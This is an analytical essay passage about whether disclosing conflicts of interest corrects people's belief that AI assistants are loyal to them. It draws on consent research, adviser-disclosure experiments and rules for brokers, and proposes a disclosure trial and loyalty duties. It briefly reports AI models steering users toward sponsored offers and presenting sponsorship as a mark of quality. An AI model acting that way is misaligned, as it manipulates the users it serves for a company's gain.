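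Patients can keep unrealistic hopes even after being given frank information. The NHS's *Effectiveness of a Multimedia Educational Intervention to Improve Understanding* summarises a randomised trial of 186 patients with advanced bowel or pancreatic cancer who were having chemotherapy that could ease their illness but not cure it. A video and booklet that gave the prognosis frankly did not change how many expected a cure. These patients were receiving treatment, not taking part in drug research, and they misjudged their odds, so their mistake resembles Susan's rather than Mark's. Still, the trial shows that people can be told clearly about their own situation and not take it in. Heynemann and colleagues also distinguish understanding information from recognising what it implies for oneself, and expect problems with the second to persist despite good communication.

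The patient also usually hears about the trial from someone she trusts. Nishimura and colleagues point out that trust and honesty may matter more than information to people who join because their doctor recommended it. To such a patient, a careful explanation of the risks is one more sign of a good doctor, so it may strengthen the belief it was supposed to correct.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

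Experiments on paid advice test this last difficulty more directly, because the adviser discloses a reason to distrust the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each guesser got a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some of the guessers with the second kind of adviser learned how their adviser was paid.

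Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed interest in high guesses suggested about $20, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested about $24. The people they advised guessed about $14, $17 and $18 on average, respectively. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by nearly $3 more than people who didn't, but their advisers had raised it by about $4, so disclosure left them with higher guesses.

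Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Or he may feel that misleading a listener is more acceptable once the listener has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. The listeners' failure to discount enough is easier to understand, since someone who knows that an adviser is paid for high guesses still doesn't know how many dollars to subtract.

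Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain gave people a choice between two lotteries, one clearly better, and had an adviser recommend the worse one. When the adviser revealed that he would gain if they took it, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Refusing now looked like accusing him of dishonesty, and some people felt that he had in effect asked them for a favour. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict of interest, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

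These results do not always hold. Ismayilov and Potters ran a similar experiment (*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, 2013) in which advisers were as likely to deceive with disclosure as without it, and listeners were as likely to follow the advice. When asked, few advisers expected disclosure to change listeners' reactions much, which would leave them little reason to exaggerate. The perverse effect in the coin experiment may therefore depend on advisers expecting listeners to discount their advice, and on a game that lets advisers inflate a number as far as they like.

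Disclosure can improve advice when advisers are free to avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict often turned down the arrangement that created it, so that they could truthfully report having none. The benefit came from the advisers' decisions before anyone read the disclosure. Customers of a firm whose whole income depends on the conflict would not get this benefit.

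Outside the laboratory, disclosure seems to have only small effects on people receiving advice. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent letters about doctors' payments from drug and device companies to some of nearly 2,000 patients before their appointments. The letters increased what patients knew about the payments but did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or whether they kept the appointment. Perhaps the patients judged the payments harmless or didn't see how a payment to their doctor could affect them. Either explanation could also apply to the book buyers who ignored the chatbot's label.

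Disclosure can also distract people from more useful information. In 2004 Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers pairs of loans and asked which was cheaper. When a broker's offer accurately disclosed the broker's pay, more people picked the wrong loan. They seem to have treated the pay as an additional cost, although the price of the loan already included it.

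### Investors who could not tell brokers from fiduciaries

Finance also offers the closest measured precedent for a mistake about loyalty. In the United States, registered investment advisers have long been fiduciaries, but for decades brokers only had to recommend investments suitable for the customer. A broker could therefore recommend whichever suitable fund paid the highest commission. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates both, asked the research organisation RAND to find out whether investors knew the difference.

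A RAND report (Hung, Clancy et al., 2008) drew on focus groups and a survey of 654 households. About 42% of respondents thought the law required brokers to act in the client's best interest, and about 49% thought so of investment advisers. The share was highest, at about 59%, for "financial advisors or consultants", a title that suggested loyalty but carried no such duty by itself. Focus group participants were still confused after the researchers explained the standards for brokers and advisers in plain language.

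Most investors were nevertheless satisfied with the person they dealt with. They may have received good service, which a broker with a weaker legal duty can still give, or they may not have known about a better fund that nobody mentioned. RAND had asked about legal duties, but the answers do not show how many investors chose a broker because they thought he had to put them first.

In 2019 the Commission responded with new rules that took effect in 2020. Brokers must now act in the customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, but their duty is still narrower than an adviser's, which is continuing. Both kinds of firm must also give customers a summary, usually two pages long, of their services, fees, conflicts and the legal standard that applies to them. RAND tested a draft of the summary in 2018. Most people in its national survey found the draft useful, but when interviewees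 had to explain what they had read, many struggled to say how the obligations of brokers and advisers differed.

In the Commission's final wording, a broker's customer reads that the firm must not put its interests ahead of hers, and then that the way the firm makes money creates conflicts with her interests. Both statements are true, but a customer who already trusts her broker could easily remember only the first.

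Another part of the change does not depend on customers reading anything. The Commission presumes a violation when a firm that is only a broker calls itself an "adviser" or "advisor". This removes one source of the false belief before a customer forms it. Firms registered as both brokers and advisers can still use the title, so their customers have to ask in which role someone is making a recommendation.

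## Whether disclosure could work better for people who delegate to AI

Developers can use an AI assistant to explain things to users in ways that a doctor with a consent form cannot. So far they have done little of this, and most of what they tell users is about accuracy.

### What companies tell users now

Milwaukee's public radio station WUWM (2026) reports that a line at the bottom of ChatGPT's home screen reminds people that they accept OpenAI's terms by sending a message. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* quotes another notice OpenAI has displayed: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Someone who follows this advice will check the address and price of a hotel the assistant suggested, but neither notice prompts them to ask why it suggested that hotel.

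The table sorts the main notices by the subjects they address.

| Notice | Loyalty | Testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service and privacy policy | In part | In part | Usually |
| "Can make mistakes" line | No | No | Yes |
| "Sponsored" label | In part | No | No |
| System card | Little | Yes, up to release | In part |
| EU notice that one is dealing with AI | No | No | No |
| US state reminders that a chatbot is not human | No | No | No |

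The terms and the privacy policy disclose the most, because companies use them to set out what they may do with conversations and to reserve the right to change the product. Rakoff relied on a privacy policy when he held that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not confidential. But few people read these documents. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 98% of participants who signed up for an invented social network missed clauses in its terms, one of which demanded their first-born child as payment.

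A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the faults it found. It is the only one of these notices that deals mainly with testing, but it is written for specialists and describes the model as it was at release. Lange counts such documents as part of the candour a developer owes people when they start using an assistant. He finds that companies do much less to inform people of later changes.

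A "Sponsored" label tells the user that somebody paid for one item. She still doesn't know whether money affected the rest of the answer.

Legally required notices mostly concern whether the user is talking to a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, developers must ensure that people learn, from the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it applies from 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and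 deployers* (2026).

The Commission expects the notice to help people adjust their trust. But it could strengthen misplaced trust in an AI's loyalty, since some people think AI is loyal because a machine has no self-interest, and the notice confirms that they are dealing with a machine. The gap between disclosing that a system is an AI and disclosing whose interests it serves is clearest with agents. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to agents that can deal with people while carrying out tasks such as scheduling appointments. If a woman has an agent phone a hotel for her, the receptionist should learn that the caller is an AI. The woman already knows that, and Article 50 does not entitle her to learn who pays the agent's developer.

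Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. New York and four other states require a reminder every three hours for all users, while California and three others require this only for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Most of these laws exempt customer service, shopping tools, productivity software and virtual assistants, so they don't cover many of the products to which people delegate purchases and paperwork.

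### How people respond to the notices

Warnings about accuracy can make people warier without helping them decide when to be wary. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people on using AI models to find health information. Telling people about the risks lowered their trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make them more confident about when to rely on a model. People who knew little about AI tended to lose more trust and gained no such confidence. Confidence is not good judgement, and people who have just learned of a danger may be right to feel less sure of themselves. Still, a notice about commissions could easily have the same effect, making people distrust an assistant's spelling corrections as much as its hotel recommendations.

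Other people take a warning as a reason for trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) studied disclaimers on information about finance, medicine and AI. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it had told them. Average trust in the AI-generated information was 3.84, above the midpoint of the scale, despite the disclaimer. That figure does not show how much people would have trusted the same information without a disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have lowered trust a little overall while raising it for some. The study also found signs that people had stopped noticing disclaimers, as they do with banner advertisements.

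Researchers disagree about reminders that a chatbot is not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as saying that it would be a mistake to expect much from them for users who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Such users already know that it isn't human. The reminders could harm lonely people, who may feel worse when a company interrupts a conversation to tell them they aren't talking to a person. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the subject and is lower in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message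 expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One case can't show that a reminder would have done harm, and the paper's argument isn't based on an experiment.

The case for reminders isn't based on an experiment either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who confided more in companion chatbots had lower well-being, and recommended making it explicit that a chatbot is not a person and can't replace human care. But unhappy people may confide more, and the finding doesn't show whether a reminder would help them. Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, writing in Undark, want frequent reminders during a conversation instead of a single disclosure at the start. Yet they also observe that most people know bots are not human and become attached to them anyway, through repeated interactions. If so, reminders would repeat what most people already know and may not change how they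 feel.

This dispute matters for loyalty because a notice about the developer's interests would tell many people something they don't know, so it might help them more than a reminder that the chatbot is a machine. It might also do more harm, since a lonely user who learns that a company profits from her attention could lose confidence in the only conversation she has that day. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

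The largest collection of human judgements about advertising in AI answers concerns where the ads should go. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations, matched each answer with an ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared every pair of the four versions, once with the ads unlabelled and once with the ads marked "Sponsored". For each pair they answered six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which felt less manipulative, for a total of 18,576 judgements.

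Ai and colleagues turned the judgements into a score for each of the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so 0.25 would mean no particular preference for a position. Without a label, people liked the ad best late in the answer (0.352, against 0.281 for an ad after it). With a label, they preferred it after the answer (0.364, against 0.252 for late in the answer). In a direct comparison, the late position would be favoured by odds of about 5 to 4 without a label, and the position after the answer by about 10 to 7 with one. People seem to like an unlabelled ad best where it blends in, but to find a labelled one disruptive in the middle of an answer.

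The label also affected the conflict between users and advertisers. People said which ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click one. Without labels, ads after the answer scored highest for clicks, although people preferred to read ads inside the text. With labels, ads after the answer scored highest on both measures. Requiring labels might therefore give companies a commercial reason to keep ads separate from answers, where Salvi's experiment suggests they influence people least.

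This study did not compare a labelled ad with an unlabelled one. The results show that people noticed the labels and read the answers differently because of them, but not whether a label changes what people believe about the assistant's loyalty. The only large experiment on people's choices found that a label with a warning had at most a modest effect.

### Chances that a consent form does not offer

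A patient signs a consent form once, often long before her misunderstanding matters. A developer could put its disclosure next to the purchase: "This hotel pays us a commission. Two others that meet your conditions do not." The user would read it while it could still change her decision.

The disclosure could also be about the user's own case. The woman in Appelbaum's interview treated herself as an exception, which is harder for a user to do when the notice names the hotel she is looking at. A specific notice should also do less damage to trust in the assistant's other work, since a notice about one commission gives no reason to doubt a grammar correction.

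People delegate to an assistant repeatedly, so a developer could repeat the notice whenever money was involved. But signs of banner blindness suggest that people would soon ignore a notice that appeared with every answer, as they do the line about mistakes. The notice would probably work best if it appeared only when the company had an interest in the outcome.

The most promising difference is that an AI assistant can discuss a disclosure with the user at length. In Nishimura and colleagues' review of consent research, longer conversations helped patients in real studies more than rewritten forms did, but they take up nurses' and doctors' time. An assistant can explain the same point five times in different words at almost no cost. It can also ask the user to say in her own words who pays for the service, and could then correct her particular mistake. The evidence for asking such questions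 is limited, since only one of the three quizzes in that review significantly improved understanding.

Developers could also disclose the alternatives instead of the motive, so that users would not have to work out how far to discount the advice. The neutral table that Maier and colleagues had users request shows them the cheaper flight. A developer could provide the table by default, which would also help people who trust the assistant too much to ask for one. The table worked when the company only encouraged its assistant to favour sponsors, though. It might fail if a company ordered its assistant to leave out competitors, and the user could not tell that a row was missing.

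### When the seller does the disclosing

All these advantages depend on the company wanting its users to understand, but the company gains when they trust the assistant. Some people would hear about the commission from the same friendly voice that recommended the hotel. In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's experiments, people found bad advice easier to refuse when a third party, rather than the adviser, disclosed the adviser's interest. An assistant that described its commission charmingly might make people trust it more, as happened with the participant in *The Transparency Trap*. In Salvi and colleagues' labelled version, the models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

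A company could prevent this by displaying a fixed text that the model can't alter or comment on. But then it would lose the conversation, the tailoring and most of the questions, which were the reasons to expect AI disclosure to work better than a consent form. As a compromise, an outside body could write the questions and the explanations of each wrong answer, and the software could choose among them.

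Before a medical trial begins, an ethics committee independent of the investigators reviews its plan and consent form, and can demand changes to either. Nobody has to approve a chatbot's notices before users see them, though a regulator may act later if they are deceptive. Companies release changes so often that human reviewers would struggle to keep up, and Ai and colleagues' results are discouraging about using AI models to review the wording instead. When they swapped the order of the two answers in each pair the models compared, even the most consistent of eight leading models changed about a quarter of its judgements.

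The product also changes after people have agreed to use it. An investigator who alters a trial in a way that matters to the participants must normally tell them and may have to ask for their consent again. Lange similarly wants developers to give notice before a material change, explain the reasons in terms that matter to users, and allow a transition period. Singh and Garofalo describe how many users wrote online of their loss and distress after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Yet a developer may change a model in many small ways, and it is hard to say which of these changes someone who uses it to book hotels would want to hear about.

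Investigators have a conflict of interest because they need volunteers. AI companies have a more persistent incentive to leave users' false belief in an AI's loyalty uncorrected, because that belief can earn them money with every purchase. A company that corrected it might lose customers to one that didn't, but a legal duty on all companies to correct it would remove that disadvantage. Competition could also encourage disclosure, since a company without advertisers might want every user to know how its rivals make money.

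I think the technology makes good disclosure easier, but the commercial arrangement makes it less likely. I would expect disclosure to work better than it does in medicine only if someone other than the seller decided what users are told, though this is a guess because no one has tested it.

### A trial of three kinds of disclosure

The trial would give all participants the same shopping assistant and real money to spend, and let them choose how much of the shopping to delegate to it. Researchers would build the assistant and have it earn a commission on some products. Half of the sponsored offers would be worse value than their rivals and half would be just as good, because a useful disclosure should put people off the bad offers but not the good ones.

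Chance would assign each person to one of three groups:

- *Ordinary notice*: a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes, a "Sponsored" label and a link to the terms.
- *Explanation*: the same notice, after a short lesson modelled on the one that Christopher and colleagues gave patients. It would explain why the company takes commissions, why its instructions outrank the user's and why it keeps changing the model after release, and what each of these means for the recommendations.
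- *Explanation with questions*: the same lesson, followed by questions about the person's own purchase. If two pairs of headphones suit her equally and one earns a commission, which will the assistant put first? Anyone who answered wrongly would get another explanation and another question.

A week later the researchers would measure belief with a different example, such as a flight, so that people could not repeat the lesson. They would also record how competent people thought the assistant was, how much they let it do unchecked, and whether they accepted the sponsored offer.

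The number of people needed depends on the size of the change that the trial has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a share p₁ to a share p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If half of the users hold the false belief about loyalty and the lesson reduces this to 35%, the study would need 167 people per group, according to the formula. It would need about 1,170 per group to detect a fall in the share accepting the sponsored offer from 61.2% to 55.5%, the difference in Salvi's experiment. The last column of the table uses a stricter test to allow for the three comparisons among the three groups.

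| Change to detect | People per group, one comparison | People per group, three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| False belief falls from 50% to 35%, and the questions classify everyone correctly | 167 | about 220 |
| The same fall, with questions only as accurate as the patients' questionnaire | about 1,590 | about 2,120 |
| Acceptance of the sponsored offer falls from 61.2% to 55.5% | about 1,170 | about 1,560 |

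The second row is so much larger because inaccurate questions would make a 15-point fall look like about 5 points. Checking the questions in interviews would therefore save more money than it cost.

A trial with 167 people per group could reliably detect only falls in acceptance of about 15 points or more. If the belief changed but the behaviour did not, researchers could not tell whether the belief was harmless or the trial was too small. Christopher and colleagues' study had the same problem with enrolment. Researchers should also decide beforehand whether a 5.7-point fall is large enough to matter. It is a sensible target for comparison with Salvi's experiment, but the starting acceptance rate could be different for offers that cost people money.

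If the explanation corrected the belief and people then delegated less, the change in belief would be the likely cause only if their opinion of the assistant's competence had stayed the same. If they delegated less but still held the belief, the explanation had only made them nervous, and they would probably refuse good offers along with bad ones.

### Changing the company instead of the belief

The other approach is to let people expect loyalty and make companies provide it. Lawmakers have taken a small step in this direction by regulating how chatbots behave. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that Oregon's and Washington's laws cover design and techniques that keep users engaged. New York went further with a law signed on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), chatbots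 covered by the law may not flatter minors, claim a personal or professional relationship with them or present themselves as authority figures. This resembles the American rule that stops most brokers from calling themselves advisers. The law doesn't give adults these protections, and banning flattery doesn't stop a chatbot from favouring a sponsor.

A duty of loyalty would address the conflict directly. Under fiduciary principles as Lange describes them, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect the company's judgement, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. Lange proposes that companies neutralise the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats users, submitting training to independent review, recording the reasons for decisions and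 making identifiable people answerable for them.

The main technical difficulty, as Lange points out, is that engagement may be harder to separate from an assistant's training than a commission is from a financial adviser's advice. A firm can change the commission without changing the advice. In a commercial assistant, the measure of engagement may be closely tied to what the developer trains the model to do, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. Read strictly, Lange's principles would then require some companies to stop optimising their assistants for engagement. Khan and Pozen's objections about enforcement and divided corporate loyalties also remain, even though Lange limits the duty to assistants that people rely on over time.

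If users were the only source of income, no advertiser or hotel could pay to influence the assistant's recommendations. This remedy is the simplest to understand and the easiest for an outsider to check. The objection is that people who can't pay would lose the service or get a worse one, and some of them would reasonably prefer a free assistant with advertisements. It also wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, since a subscription company still profits from keeping people subscribed.

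Outside auditors could look for what no user can see, such as a training objective that favours profitable conversations. For decisions about monitoring harm, Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial tie to the developer, can see its training data and cost estimates, and have the authority to publish what they find. An audit on those terms could catch a bias that appears in every answer. But somebody has to pay the reviewers, and they examine a particular version, which the developer may replace the following month. A seal of approval could also encourage the false belief about testing, since people might take "audited" to mean "finished". California's new law on companion chatbots partly deals with changing versions by requiring operators who admit children to reassess the risks before releasing a substantially modified chatbot (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot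 Child Safety Requirements*). However, the operators carry out these assessments themselves, and the assessments cover children's safety, not conflicts of interest.

Unlike disclosure, all these remedies would help people who don't read disclosures. Maier and colleagues think price-comparison sites could protect travellers from overpriced flights, but that the only protection for the borrowers in their payday-loan experiment is to train models not to promote such loans. But disclosure is cheaper, can start at once and leaves people free to accept a conflict of interest they don't mind.

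A duty of loyalty would not resolve the false belief about testing, because the assistant would still not be a finished product. Even a loyal developer would discover faults after release and have to change the model to correct them. It could freeze a version for customers who valued stability, but they would keep its faults too. The only remedy for this half of the misconception is to tell people that the product is still changing, and to tell them again when a change affects the decisions they have delegated.
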